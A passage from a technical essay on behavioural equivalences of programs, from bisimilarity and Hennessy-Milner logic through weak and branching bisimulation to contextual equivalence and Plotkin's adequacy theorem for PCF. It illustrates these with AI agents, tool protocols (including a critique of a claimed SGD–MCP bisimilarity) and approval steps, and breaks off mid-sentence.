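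Hennessy and Milner's original logic included negation. Montesi and colleagues leave it out and instead negate a formula by swapping true with false, ∧ with ∨, and ⟨a⟩ with [a]. Making these swaps in the formula above gives ⟨open⟩[discard]false, which describes B's fault, that it can open into a state where discarding is impossible.

### The Hennessy-Milner theorem

A transition system is image-finite if each state has finitely many successors under each label. The Hennessy-Milner theorem states that in an image-finite system, two states are bisimilar if and only if they satisfy the same formulas.

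Bisimilar states satisfy the same formulas, whether or not the system is image-finite. Suppose a bisimulation R relates s to t and s satisfies φ. We prove by induction on the structure of φ that t also satisfies φ. The cases true, false, ∧ and ∨ are immediate.

- If φ is ⟨a⟩ψ, some step labelled a leads from s to a state s′ that satisfies ψ. Then t has a matching step to a state t′ that R relates to s′, and t′ satisfies ψ by the induction hypothesis.
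- If φ is [a]ψ, take any step labelled a from t to some t′. A matching step leads from s to a related state s′, which satisfies ψ because s satisfies [a]ψ. So t′ satisfies ψ as well.

For the other direction, let R relate all pairs of states that satisfy the same formulas. Suppose R relates s to t, and s has a step labelled a to s′ that t cannot match. Image-finiteness lets us list the successors of t under a as t₁, …, tₙ. None of them satisfies exactly the same formulas as s′, so for each tᵢ there is a formula φᵢ that is true in s′ and false in tᵢ. (If the difference is a formula true in tᵢ and false in s′, we negate it.) Then

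⟨a⟩(φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ)

is true in s. It is false in t, since each successor of t fails at least one of the conjuncts. But s and t were supposed to satisfy the same formulas, so t must be able to match the step after all. If t has no successors under a, the formula ⟨a⟩true does the same job.

If a state has infinitely many successors, the proof would need an infinite conjunction, which the logic does not have. The theorem itself fails for the retrying agents. They are not bisimilar, but no formula can distinguish them, just as none of Milner's stages could, because each formula describes behaviour only up to a fixed number of steps.

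Even in an image-finite system, the theorem does not provide a way to compute a bisimulation. In *Bisimulations in second-order arithmetic*, Takeda and Yokoyama (2026) analyse the theorem for Kripke models, which are transition systems with labels on the states instead of the steps. They prove that the theorem is equivalent to ACA₀ over RCA₀. RCA₀ is a weak theory that roughly captures computable mathematics, and ACA₀ is a stronger one that also provides every set definable by a formula of arithmetic. Their proof turns any one-to-one function on the natural numbers into two image-finite models, and applying the theorem to these models yields the function's range, which can be uncomputable. This limit does not affect finite control programs, because partition refinement always finishes on them.

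Montesi and colleagues checked the whole theorem in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and added it to CSLib, Lean's computer science library. Lean's automation proved every case of the first direction, with one hint for ⟨a⟩ψ. The converse follows the argument above and needed more manual work. The result applies to any labelled transition system with a proof of image-finiteness, including the automata and the process language CCS already in CSLib. A developer who models an agent's control program there can use the theorem without proving it again, though Lean cannot check that the model describes the real agent.

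Montesi and colleagues leave for later the equivalences that ignore silent steps and the fixed-point operators needed for formulas about unboundedly long runs. Without these operators, no single formula can express the rule "never delete unless the input just before the confirmation was a request". Bisimilar states still either both satisfy this rule or both violate it, because it depends only on their traces, which are the same.

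### Exchanging agents inside a larger system

Agents usually run alongside other programs, so a developer who replaces one agent with an equivalent one wants the new system to be equivalent to the old one. An equivalence that guarantees this is called a congruence.

Suppose s ∼ t, and let s ∥ u be a parallel composition in which s and u must take certain shared steps together and can take all other steps alone. To show that s ∥ u ∼ t ∥ u, let R relate s′ ∥ u′ to t′ ∥ u′ whenever s′ ∼ t′, for every state u′ of the surrounding program. If s′ takes a step alone, t′ can match it. If u′ takes a step alone, it can take the same step alongside t′. If s′ and u′ take a shared step, t′ can match it by taking a step with the same label together with u′. In every case R relates the resulting states, so R is a bisimulation.

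CCS synchronises its processes slightly differently, but Noll and Thiemann state that bisimilarity is a congruence there too and is sensitive to deadlock, where no component of a system can proceed.

Trace equivalence can miss a deadlock. Suppose A and B each run in parallel with a user program U that performs open, then discard, then stops, and all three actions (open, save and discard) are shared. A ∥ U always finishes, but B ∥ U gets stuck if B has moved to B1, because B1 accepts only save and U offers only discard. The two systems still have the same traces: the empty sequence, open, and open followed by discard. Parallel composition preserves trace equivalence, but trace equivalence doesn't distinguish a system that has halted after open from one that is about to continue.

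Comparing complete traces too, meaning those after which nothing more can happen, detects the deadlock, since open on its own is a complete trace of B ∥ U but not of A ∥ U. But the resulting equivalence is not a congruence, because A and B on their own have the same complete traces. *Bisimulation Can't Be Traced* (Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, 2003) gives this pair, with other labels, as the standard example of processes that look equivalent in isolation but differ in context.

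Parallel composition is only one way to combine programs. Rather than prove congruence separately for each operator in a language, one can check the form of the rules that define it. *Lean and Full Congruence Formats for Recursion* (2017) describes several formats that guarantee congruence for every operator whose rules fit them, the first of which was Robert de Simone's. The GSOS format, by Bloom, Istrail and Meyer, adds rules that depend on a component being unable to take some step, such as a rule that lets a supervisor intervene only when an agent cannot discard. The tyft/tyxt format instead adds lookahead, so that a rule can depend on several future steps of a component.

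### Between traces and bisimilarity

*The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum* (van Glabbeek, 1990) orders eleven equivalences from trace equivalence, the coarsest, to bisimilarity, the finest. A later version, *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum I*, covers fifteen. Van Glabbeek explains most of them by imagining the agent in a black box and varying the controls on the outside.

For trace equivalence, the box has only a display that shows the current action. For failures equivalence, the observer can also block or allow each action with a switch, and can see when the agent stops because it refuses everything allowed. A and B are not failures equivalent because only B can refuse discard after open. Testing equivalence, which De Nicola and Hennessy introduced, is the same as failures equivalence for agents without internal steps and with finitely many options in each state. It compares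 agents by whether, after each trace, they *must* accept at least one of a given set of actions. After open, A must accept discard but B need not, so testing equivalence also distinguishes them.

For simulation equivalence, in which each agent simulates the other, the observer can't block actions but can copy the box at any moment and run the copies separately. The table compares four pairs, which are examples from van Glabbeek and from Bloom and colleagues with new labels. A dot means "followed by" and a plus sign marks a choice.

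| Agents compared | Traces | Testing | Simulation | Bisimilarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open.save and open.save + open | same | differ | same | differ |
| open.(save + discard) and open.save + open.discard | same | differ | differ | differ |
| open.edit.save + open.edit.discard and open.(edit.save + edit.discard) | same | same | differ | differ |
| open.(edit.save + edit.discard) and open.(edit.save + edit.discard) + open.edit.save | same | same | same | differ |

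In the first pair, the second agent may get stuck after open. Simulation equivalence doesn't detect this because it requires only that each agent can do what the other does. The second pair is A and B. In the third pair, one agent commits to save or discard on opening the document and the other does so on editing it. Either way, a user who edits the document ends up with one option, so testing finds no difference. An observer who copies the agents after open might tell them apart, because only copies of the second can end differently from one another. Testing and simulation equivalence both lie between trace equivalence and bisimilarity, but neither implies the other.

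Ready simulation combines the two by also requiring related states to have the same actions available, but it still equates the fourth pair. *When Are Prime Formulae Characteristic?* (2024) also defines trace simulation, which requires related states to have the same traces. Trace simulation separates the fourth pair because the extra open step leads to a state from which discard is unreachable.

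Logging refusals also helps tell agents apart. Van Glabbeek describes a machine on which the observer presses a button for each action and sees whether the agent accepts or refuses it. A refusal leaves the state unchanged. If each state has finitely many options, comparing these records gives failure trace equivalence, which is finer than testing equivalence. If every refusal were logged, ordinary traces would therefore distinguish A from B, though the last two pairs in the table would still look the same.

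### Whether bisimilarity is too strict

Bloom and colleagues argue that bisimilarity "makes too many distinctions between programs". They think two programs should count as different only if placing them in some larger program can produce a visible difference. They prove that no context built from GSOS operators gives the fourth pair different complete traces, and that two programs are ready simulation equivalent exactly when no such context can distinguish them in this way.

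The formula ⟨open⟩[edit]⟨save⟩true separates the pair. It requires a way of opening after which every possible edit leaves save available, and only the agent with the extra open step has one. To confirm this by experiment, an observer would have to know that every possible outcome of the edit had been tried. Milner imagined that each choice depends on the weather, which the observer controls and which comes in finitely many kinds. Larsen and Skou instead gave each step a probability, so that an observer could repeat an experiment until a missed outcome became very unlikely. Van Glabbeek reports the objection that both abilities are "rather unrealistic". Bisimilarity seems too fine for an ordinary tester and too coarse for observers with these abilities, who could also detect differences it ignores, such as which weather leads to which step or how likely each step is.

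This is a good objection to treating every failure of bisimilarity as a fault, but a much weaker one to using bisimilarity to prove that a replacement is safe. Bisimilar systems are also equivalent under every coarser equivalence in the spectrum, so if bisimilarity is too strict, the check may reject a safe replacement, but it won't miss a deadlock.

What is observable also depends on which contexts are allowed. *Structured Operational Semantics and Bisimulation as a Congruence* shows that contexts built from pure tyft/tyxt operators, which have lookahead, distinguish exactly the same states as 2-nested simulation equivalence, and van Glabbeek shows that this equivalence separates the fourth pair. He considers lookahead an unnatural power for a tester, but time-outs are common in software. *Failure Trace Semantics for a Process Algebra with Time-outs* (2020) proves that once a language has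 time-outs, neither trace equivalence nor failures equivalence is a congruence. A developer who had used testing equivalence to justify replacing an agent would need a new argument if someone later wrapped the agent in a program with a time-out.

Some observers can control a software agent's random choices. A developer who can copy the agent's full state and set its random generator can rerun one step under many seeds, but a customer who reaches the agent only through a chat window can't.

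Bisimilarity is also easier to prove. Although *Fair Testing* argues for testing equivalences, it describes bisimulation as having a "rather elegant proof theory". Checking a bisimulation only requires comparing single steps from each pair of states. The direct method for comparing traces tracks the set of all states an agent might be in after each sequence, so an agent with n states can have up to 2ⁿ sets to check.

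Van Glabbeek thinks the right equivalence depends on the environment and on what the user cares about. When a proof of bisimilarity fails in an image-finite system, a separating formula can help with that choice. If the formula is [open]⟨discard⟩true, the difference is a refusal that users will meet, so the developer should fix the replacement. If the states differ only on a formula like ⟨open⟩[edit]⟨save⟩true, and nothing around the agent can copy it or look ahead, testing equivalence is probably the fairer standard.

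## Choosing what an observer can see

Whether two agents count as equivalent depends on which of their steps carry visible labels. Suppose agent D receives a request and replies at once, while agent T receives the same request, makes a private model call to plan its answer, and then replies.

| State | Possible steps |
|---|---|
| D | request, go to D1 |
| D1 | reply, go to D |
| T | request, go to T1 |
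| T1 | plan, go to T2 |
| T2 | reply, go to T |

An operator who reads the logs sees the plan step, so for this observer the two agents differ even in their traces. A customer sees only requests and replies, so we model this observer by relabelling the plan step as τ, the usual label for a silent step. The earlier definition of bisimulation treats τ like any other label, so the agents are still not bisimilar. The attacker plays request and then τ from T1, and D1 has no τ step to answer with.

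### Weak and branching bisimilarity

Write t ⇒ t′ if t can reach t′ by zero or more silent steps. De Frutos Escrig, Keiren and Willemse (2016), in *Games for Bisimulations and Abstraction*, define a weak bisimulation as a symmetric relation R with the following property. Whenever R relates s to t and s has a step labelled a to s′, either

- a is τ and R relates s′ to t, so t need not move, or
- t ⇒ t₁, t₁ has a step labelled a to t₂, t₂ ⇒ t′, and R relates s′ to t′.

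States are weakly bisimilar if some weak bisimulation relates them. The pairs (D,T), (D1,T1) and (D1,T2) and their reversals form a weak bisimulation, so D and T are weakly bisimilar. D1 matches T1's planning step by staying where it is, and T1 matches D1's reply by planning and then replying.

Some silent steps do make a difference to the customer. Compare three agents that are about to send an email, where a dot again means "followed by" and a plus sign marks a choice:

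- V = cancel + send
- W = cancel + τ.send
- W′ = cancel + τ.send + send

V accepts a cancellation until it sends. W can silently commit to sending, after which it no longer accepts one. V and W are not weakly bisimilar, because V can match W's silent step only by staying in its current state, where it still accepts a cancellation. *A short introduction to process theory* (2016) gives the general rule that one can leave out a silent step only if the process loses no capabilities by taking it.

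The example also shows that weak bisimilarity is not a congruence for choice. The agents send and τ.send are weakly bisimilar, but adding the option to cancel turns them into V and W, which are not. *Divergence-Preserving Branching Bisimilarity* (Luttik, 2020) describes the standard repair, a "root condition" that requires each agent to match the other's first step with a step of the same label, so only a τ can match an initial τ.

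W and W′ are weakly bisimilar, since W can match the extra send by committing and then sending. *Linear-Time–Branching-Time Spectroscopy Accounting for Silent Steps* (2023) uses this pair, with other labels, to show what weak bisimilarity misses. W can send an email only once cancelling is impossible, so a cancellation can never race with a send. W′ can send while it still accepts cancel, so a developer who relied on weak bisimilarity to replace W with W′ could introduce a race condition.

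Branching bisimilarity distinguishes W from W′ because it also constrains the intermediate states. In the second case of the definition, t ⇒ t₁, t₁ has a step labelled a to t′, and R must relate s to t₁ as well as s′ to t′. To match the direct send of W′, W first has to move to its committed state. R would then have to relate that state to W′, but W′ can cancel and the committed state cannot match that step. D and T are branching bisimilar, because T2 can still do everything that D1 can.

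Luttik describes a logic for branching bisimilarity that replaces ⟨a⟩ and [a] with a "just-before" operator. The formula φ a ψ holds in a state if silent steps can lead from it to a state where φ holds, and a step labelled a can then lead directly to a state where ψ holds. With "cancel is possible" as φ, send as a and true as ψ, the formula holds for W′ but not for W.

### Endless reasoning, delay and cost

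Neither equivalence accounts for divergence, an endless run of silent steps. Let L be an agent that has received a request and can either reply, like D1, or take a silent step back to L. Then L and D1 are branching bisimilar, because D1 can match each silent step by doing nothing, even though L may plan forever and never reply. An agent that can only loop silently is also branching bisimilar to one that has stopped. De Frutos Escrig and colleagues note that a diverging system can look "stuck" from outside. The customer may not care whether the agent is looping or has stopped, but an operator who pays for each model call will.

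Divergence also complicates the game between attacker and defender. If the defender could answer any challenge with a silent step and delay matching it until a later round, it could follow a silent loop forever and win a game it should lose. To prevent this, the version by de Frutos Escrig and colleagues gives the defender a reward whenever it matches a challenge or the attacker switches to a new one. The defender wins an infinite game only if it earns infinitely many rewards.

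Adding a condition to branching bisimulation separates L from D1. Suppose R relates s to t, and s starts an infinite silent run whose states are all related to t. Then t must be able to reach, by one or more silent steps, a state that R relates to some state on the run. D1 has no silent steps, so it fails this condition. Checking only that both agents can diverge would be too weak. Suppose one agent lets the user cancel throughout an endless run of planning, while the other can plan endlessly only after it has stopped accepting cancellations. Both can diverge, but the added condition separates them.

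Luttik calls the resulting equivalence divergence-preserving branching bisimilarity. It is the coarsest congruence for parallel composition that preserves all formulas of CTL* without the "next" operator, a logic for statements such as "the agent eventually replies". A slightly coarser equivalence preserves the same formulas in an older translation but equates stopping with looping, which makes it unsafe in larger systems. A looping component may take every step and keep an agent running beside it from ever moving, which a stopped component cannot do.

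All these equivalences still ignore how long a finite silent run takes and what it costs. D and T remain equivalent even if T makes a thousand model calls before each reply. A user program that gives up after two seconds could tell them apart, and so could anyone who sees the bill. Brengos, Miculan and Peressotti (2014), in *Behavioural equivalences for coalgebras with unobservable moves*, point out that internal steps can have observable effects in systems with quantities or resources. Milner's method of allowing silent steps before and after each match does not generally carry over to such systems, and researchers have proposed several competing definitions. For an agent with a budget, the simplest remedy is to include the cost in the label. If the label on T's reply step includes the number of tokens billed, even weak bisimilarity distinguishes T from D.

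### A claimed equivalence between two tool protocols

*Formal Semantics for Agentic Tool Protocols* (Schlapbach, 2026) claims that two ways of connecting an agent to outside services, Schema-Guided Dialogue (SGD) and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), are bisimilar. SGD is a research framework in which a dialogue model reads a description of each service at run time. MCP, which Anthropic introduced, is an industry standard for connecting language-model applications to tools.

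In Schlapbach's model, an SGD service is an Intent with a name, a description, required and optional slots (parameters) and a flag t, which is true for transactions that need the user's approval. An MCP service is a Tool with a name, a description and a schema for its parameters. The main rules are these:

| Stage | SGD | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| Request | on invoke, Intent goes to Execute if all required slots are present, and otherwise to Error | on call, Tool goes to Validate |
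| Validation | no separate step | Validate goes silently to Execute if the parameters conform to the schema, and otherwise to Error |
| Execution | on execute, Execute goes to Result; if t is true, the rule has approval as a premise | on execute, Execute goes to Result |

A mapping Φ turns each Intent into a Tool with the same name and description. The Tool's schema lists the required slots and gives every slot's type, description and any permitted values. Φ drops the flag t. A second definition matches the label invoke with call, execute with execute, and the collection of a slot value with τ.

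The theorem states that every SGD process S is strongly bisimilar to Φ(S). The proof uses the relation of all pairs (S, Φ(S)) and proceeds by induction on the structure of S. In the central case, an Intent moves to Execute on invoke, and the Tool matches this with call followed by the silent validation. If a required slot is missing, both processes end in an error. Schlapbach infers that both protocols have the same traces, up to renaming of labels.

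### Auditing the proof

The objections that follow are not Schlapbach's, though he does suggest that checking his pen-and-paper proofs by computer could expose "residual gaps".

The proof does not fit the stated definition. Strong bisimulation requires each step to be matched by a single step. When the Intent moves to Execute, the Tool moves only to Validate, so the relation would have to contain the pair (Execute, Validate). The pair is missing, and adding it would not fix the proof, because Execute can perform execute immediately while Validate can only take a silent step. Weak bisimulation allows a call followed by a silent validation. Validation has only one possible outcome for given parameters, so the step removes no capabilities and even branching bisimilarity would allow it.

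Other problems remain under the weak definition. Φ maps Execute to ToolCall, for which the MCP rules provide no step, although the proof compares Execute with MCP's own Execute. Mapping Execute to MCP's Execute would fix this. Φ also has no clause for collecting slots, so the theorem covers processes on which Φ is undefined. One can fix this by restricting the theorem or extending Φ.

The SGD rule checks only that the required slots are present, while the generated MCP schema also restricts their values. In one of Schlapbach's examples, a flight service accepts ZRH, JFK or LHR as the origin. A request with the origin CDG would go to Execute in SGD but to Error in MCP. The equivalence therefore holds only for requests with valid values, unless SGD performs the same check.

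The rules also hide the result of a call. Schlapbach lists labels for results and errors, but no rule produces them, so two tools that return different answers look the same. With such rules added, the error cases would no longer match as written, because SGD reports missing slots, MCP reports a validation error, and the definition of matching labels requires errors of the same type.

Approval causes the most serious difficulty. Φ maps two Intents that differ only in the flag t to the same Tool, because it drops the flag. If the theorem were true, each Intent would be bisimilar to that Tool and therefore, by transitivity, to the other Intent. The flag would then make no observable difference, even though Schlapbach calls it critical for safety.

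What happens when a user refuses approval? The SGD rules do not cover this case, and Execute does not even record the flag that decides which rule applies. Assume that someone has repaired the other faults and that Execute carries the flag. The answer then depends on how approval enters the model:

| Treatment of approval in SGD | Same traces as MCP? | Weakly bisimilar to MCP? |
|---|---|---|
| users always approve, and this is invisible | yes | yes |
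| a refusal settled in advance removes the execute step | no | no |
| a silent step approves or refuses | yes | no |
| a visible step approves or refuses | no | no |

If a silent step decides whether the user approves, SGD can reach a state in which execution is impossible, while MCP can always go on to execute after a valid call. Both have the same traces because the user approves in some runs. The theorem therefore holds only if users never refuse, in which case asking for approval serves no purpose. One can defend the narrower result that calls in SGD and MCP are branching bisimilar for valid requests to services that need no approval.

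### The lost transaction flag and its repair

Schlapbach recognises that the mapping loses information. Mapping an Intent to a Tool and back leaves the Intent's transaction flag undefined, and he argues that the flag can't be reliably guessed from descriptions. His example is a tool called delete_user, whose schema contains only a user ID. He concludes that MCP lacks a machine-readable transaction flag, structured error recovery, declared dependencies between tools and a formal approval procedure.

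He proposes an extension, MCP+, in which a tool also declares its side effects (read, write, delete or none), whether it requires approval, how it can fail and which other tools it depends on. A type rule forces every tool that writes or deletes to require approval. When called, such a tool waits for a confirmation, then executes if the answer is yes or returns "cancelled" if it is no.

This is an improvement because refusal now has a defined outcome and the tool cannot execute before it receives a confirmation. But the guarantee depends on accurate metadata, because a server that declares a deletion tool as "read" avoids the approval step.

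Schlapbach's further claim that MCP+ and SGD are fully equivalent, and that translating in either direction and back changes nothing, does not follow from his definitions. Translating a "delete" tool into SGD sets its flag to true, and translating it back produces a "write" tool. The SGD rules still lack a refusal step and a "cancelled" result, so they would need the same repair before the two could match.

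### Replacing labels with contexts

One can also compare programs by placing them inside larger programs, without choosing labels. *More about equality (graduate only)* defines a context as a closed term with a single hole anywhere in it. Two programs are contextually equivalent if filling the hole with either one gives the same observable result in every context. For functional programs, the results usually count as the same if both versions terminate with indistinguishable values or neither terminates. *Equivalence in functional languages with effects* traces the idea to work by Morris in 1968 and Plotkin in 1975.

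This definition needs fewer decisions about labels, but a proof of equivalence must cover infinitely many contexts. Theorems showing that contextual equivalence coincides with bisimilarity make these proofs manageable. Pitts proves such a theorem for a small functional language with lazy lists, generalising a lemma that Milner published in 1977.

Abadi, Blanchet and Fournet (2016), in *The Applied Pi Calculus*, prove a similar theorem for programs that exchange messages and use cryptography. Their contexts represent attackers, who can run beside a program, send it messages and compute with whatever they receive. Observational equivalence is the largest symmetric relation for which related programs

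- can send messages on the same channels, possibly after some internal steps,
- can match each other's internal runs and reach related programs again, and
- remain related in every context that runs alongside them.

Labelled bisimilarity replaces the condition about contexts with a requirement that each program match the other's individual inputs and outputs, possibly with internal steps before and after. It also requires static equivalence, meaning that the messages the two programs have sent so far satisfy the same equations. For example, suppose one agent publishes two unrelated random tokens, and another publishes a random token k and its hash f(k). Both then stop, so no later step can reveal a difference. But an attacker who receives the two values as x and y can test whether f(x) = y. The attacker could not distinguish an agent that publishes f(k) and g(k), where f and g are independent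 hash functions, from the one that publishes unrelated tokens.

Abadi and colleagues prove that observational equivalence and labelled bisimilarity coincide. A developer can therefore check single steps and static equivalence, and the result covers every attacker the calculus can express. Part of the proof requires a context that detects each labelled step. To detect an input, *A simple proof of the coincidence of observational and labeled equivalence* (Mironov, 2025) uses a context that offers the message and removes a flag from a fresh channel once the program has accepted it. An equivalent program can make the flag disappear only by accepting the message too. However, Mironov's definition of labelled bisimilarity omits static equivalence, so his version of the theorem does not hold as stated. The definition would equate the agent that publishes k and f(k) with the one that publishes unrelated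 tokens, although a context can tell them apart.

Even an observer who can use every context in this calculus cannot count internal steps. The reasoning agent T would still be equivalent to D, because the definition lets programs match internal runs of different lengths.

### Observers that read source code

The contexts described so far interact with a program but cannot inspect its text. Some languages allow this, for example through fexprs, which are procedures that receive the source expressions of their arguments instead of their values. Unlike an ordinary procedure, an fexpr can distinguish 2 + 2 from 4.

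Mitchell Wand proved in 1998 that adding fexprs to the pure lambda calculus makes contextual equivalence trivial. According to *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme* (DAY, 2012), two terms are then contextually equivalent only if they are identical up to the names of bound variables. The rewritten deletion assistant Q gives the same outputs as P on every history, but a context that uses fexprs can tell them apart by their code. A server that releases a password only to programs with an approved cryptographic hash is a more familiar observer of this kind.

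An observer that can read an agent's program can also affect how the agent should act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Suppose a program C cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit C, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because C would defect against it.

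Now let C′ be C with an added comment, so that it still checks for the original text of C. C and C′ compute the same function from an opponent's text to a move. But when C′ plays C, C′ cooperates because its opponent's text matches, while C defects because the comment prevents a match. The player who added the comment gets the worst outcome, whereas two copies of C would have cooperated.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) shows how a program can use its opponent's code to decide whether to cooperate, without requiring that code to match its own. The paper's FairBot cooperates if it can prove, in a formal theory of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. Let A and B be the statements that the first and second cooperate, and let □X mean that X is provable. The theory proves that A holds exactly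 when □B does, and that B holds exactly when □A does. It therefore proves that □(A ∧ B) implies A ∧ B. By Löb's theorem, a theory that proves "□X implies X" also proves X, so both FairBots cooperate.

FairBot is a less strict observer than C, because a comment or a renamed variable need not affect what it can prove. But a practical version can search only for proofs up to some maximum length. It may cooperate with one program and defect against another that behaves identically, if the proof that the second program cooperates exceeds that length.

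## How adequacy theorems link a specification to behaviour

Comparing two agents in every context is rarely practical, so a common shortcut is to assign each agent a mathematical object and compare the objects. For the deletion assistant P, the object could be β₀, its function from input histories to outputs. The shortcut needs an adequacy theorem, which states that if two programs have the same object, no permitted observer can tell them apart when they run.

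### Running a program and interpreting it

An operational semantics is a set of rules for running programs. If programs return values, it defines a partial function from programs to values, with no value for a program that runs forever. A denotational semantics assigns a denotation to every phrase of the language, including phrases that are not complete programs. It should be compositional, meaning that the denotation of a phrase depends only on the denotations of its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Games, Full Abstraction and Full Completeness* (2017) illustrates this with "c₁, then c₂", where c₁ and c₂ are commands that denote functions on states. The sequence denotes the function that applies c₁'s function and then c₂'s.

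Three properties relate the two kinds of semantics:

- Soundness: if a program evaluates to a value, the program and the value have the same denotation.
- Adequacy: if two phrases have the same denotation, they are observationally equivalent, so exchanging them inside any program leaves its result unchanged.
- Full abstraction: two phrases have the same denotation exactly when they are observationally equivalent.

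Two useless semantics show that soundness and adequacy are independent. In the first, every phrase denotes its own text. Adequacy holds because only identical phrases have equal denotations, but soundness fails because 1 + 1 evaluates to 2, which is a different text. In the second, every phrase denotes the same object. Soundness holds because evaluation never changes the denotation, but adequacy fails because even phrases that behave differently have equal denotations. The table also includes two semantics for the language PCF, which are described below.

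| Semantics | Sound | Adequate | Fully abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| every phrase denotes its own text | yes only for values, so no | yes | no |
| every phrase denotes the same object | yes | no | no |
| standard model of PCF | yes | yes | no |
| standard model of PCF with a parallel conditional | yes | yes | yes |

Authors use "adequacy" in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a semantics computationally adequate if a program evaluates to v exactly when it has the same denotation as v. This definition includes soundness, so a semantics in which each program denotes its own text fails it. *A quantum let within the lambda calculus* (Díaz-Caro and Miguez, 2026) lists soundness and adequacy as separate results. *Powerdomains and nondeterminism in synthetic domain theory* (Niu and Sekiyama, 2026) uses "computational adequacy" for agreement between denotational and operational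 semantics at the base type. Its "observational adequacy" theorem relates the denotational semantics to a third, intermediate semantics. *A Linear-Time Branching-Time Spectrum for Behavioral Specification Theories* (2016) describes a specification logic as "adequate for bisimilarity". Anyone relying on an adequacy theorem therefore has to check what it compares and for which programs.

### Plotkin's theorem for PCF

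PCF is a small functional language with numbers, truth values, functions and recursion. Plotkin (1977) studied it in *LCF Considered as a Programming Language*. A PCF program is a term of base type without free variables, so it can return only a number or a truth value. Functions occur as parts of programs, and we observe them by applying them to arguments.

In the standard model, a term of number type denotes a natural number or ⊥, which means no result. Function types contain all continuous functions, which are those that need only finite information about their input to produce any finite piece of output. A recursive definition denotes its least solution, the one with the least information. For example, the term Ω is defined by x = x. Every value solves this equation, and the least solution is ⊥, which matches the fact that running Ω never terminates.

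Plotkin proved that a program evaluates to a constant c if and only if it has the same denotation as c. The forward direction, soundness, follows by checking that each evaluation rule preserves denotations. The converse is harder because it requires proving that a program that denotes 3, for example, stops and returns 3.

This can't be proved directly by induction on the structure of programs, because parts of a program may be functions, which do not evaluate to constants. Plotkin therefore proves a stronger property, which he calls computability. A program is computable if it evaluates to c whenever it denotes c. A function is computable if it gives a computable result for every computable argument. He then proves by induction that every term is computable.

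Recursion is the difficult case. Plotkin approximates the recursion operator Y by operators Y⁽ⁿ⁾, which unfold a definition at most n times and then diverge. If a program that uses Y denotes 3, continuity implies that some version with Y⁽ⁿ⁾ also denotes 3. That version evaluates to 3 by the cases already proved. The original program can unfold its definitions at least as often, so it also evaluates to 3.

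The theorem covers only base types, but it yields observational equivalence at every type. Suppose M and N have the same denotation, and the program C[M], the context C with M in its hole, evaluates to c.

1. By soundness, C[M] denotes c.
2. By compositionality, C[N] has the same denotation as C[M], so it also denotes c.
3. By the harder half of the theorem, C[N] evaluates to c.

The argument also works with M and N exchanged, so replacing one with the other in a program never changes the program's observable result. This holds even if M and N are functions, to which the theorem does not apply directly.

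Plotkin also points out that at most one evaluation function can satisfy his theorem for a given denotational semantics, so the denotations determine the results of all programs. The evaluation function does not determine the denotations, because he gives other denotational semantics that satisfy the theorem for the same function.

### Why the standard model of PCF is not fully abstract

Suppose a function f combines the verdicts of two checks, either of which may run forever. Plotkin's counterexample uses two terms, T₀ and T₁, that subject f to three tests:

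- f(true, Ω) must return true.
- f(Ω, true) must return true.
- f(false, false) must return false.

If f passes all three, T₀ returns 0 and T₁ returns 1. Otherwise both run forever.

To pass all three tests, f has to evaluate both arguments in parallel and stop as soon as one returns true. No PCF function can do this. A function that ignores both arguments gives the same answer in every test, and one that evaluates either argument first runs forever when that argument is Ω. Plotkin's "activity lemma" makes this reasoning precise. T₀ and T₁ therefore never return anything inside a PCF program, so they are observationally equivalent. But the standard model contains the missing function, known as parallel-or, and T₀ and T₁ give different results for it, so their denotations differ.

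Plotkin notes a practical drawback of proof systems based on denotations, which may be unable to prove that T₀ and T₁ are equivalent, although they are. This is the same kind of error as rejecting a safe replacement because it is not bisimilar to the original. Adequacy rules out the more dangerous error of treating two programs as equivalent when a PCF context can distinguish them.

Plotkin proved that adding a parallel conditional to PCF restores full abstraction. But the addition also lets observers distinguish T₀ from T₁, so a developer who had swapped one for the other because they were equivalent in PCF would now have a fault. Terms with the same denotation in the standard model are still equivalent after the addition, because the model is adequate for the larger language too. The extra functions in the model that prevent full abstraction for PCF therefore make denotational proofs of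 equivalence more robust.

The alternative is to remove the extra functions from the model. Milner constructed a fully abstract model by identifying observationally equivalent terms and adding limits. This shows that such a model exists, but the construction presupposes the equivalence that the model was meant to establish. Ralph Loader later proved that observational equivalence is undecidable even for the version of PCF whose only base type is truth values. *Game Semantics* concludes that no model containing exactly the PCF-definable functions can have an effective presentation. Partition refinement always decides equivalence for finite machines, but once programs can take functions as arguments, finite data no longer guarantee a decision procedure.

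### Adequacy from the form of the rules

Plotkin's proof has to treat each construct of PCF separately. *Towards a Mathematical Operational Semantics* (Turi and Plotkin, 1997) instead derives adequacy for every language whose operational rules have a certain form.

Suppose a developer adds a dry-run mode to the deletion assistant. If s outputs o on input i and moves to s′, then on the same input dry(s) moves to dry(s′) and outputs noop if o is delete, and o otherwise. The programs are now p0, p1, dry(p0), dry(dry(p0)) and so on. The rules turn this set of programs into a machine, called the operational model.

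The final coalgebra, whose states are the behaviours themselves, provides a denotational model. The operation dry replaces every delete in a behaviour with noop. One can therefore find out what dry(p0) does either by running it and recording its outputs or by applying dry to β₀, the behaviour of p0. Turi and Plotkin's theory guarantees that the results agree.

Both models are bialgebras, which are sets with operations for the constructs of the language and transitions that follow its rules. The operational model is the initial bialgebra, which means that exactly one map from it to any other bialgebra preserves both operations and transitions. This map sends each program to its denotation. The semantics is compositional because the map preserves operations. The map also preserves transitions, so a program and its denotation have the same behaviour, and two programs with the same denotation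 therefore behave alike. Turi and Plotkin thus obtain adequacy for every bialgebra at once. In the final bialgebra, a program's denotation is its behaviour, so the semantics is also fully abstract for behavioural equivalence.

Comparing denotations can remove the need to construct a bisimulation. The behaviours of p0 and p1, β₀ and β₁, differ only on the history y, where β₀ gives noop and β₁ gives delete. The operation dry removes this difference, so dry(p0) and dry(p1) are bisimilar even though p0 and p1 are not.

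To state the required form of the rules, let Σ describe the constructs of the language and F the type of machine. Let Σ*X be the set of terms built from elements of X. The rules must define functions

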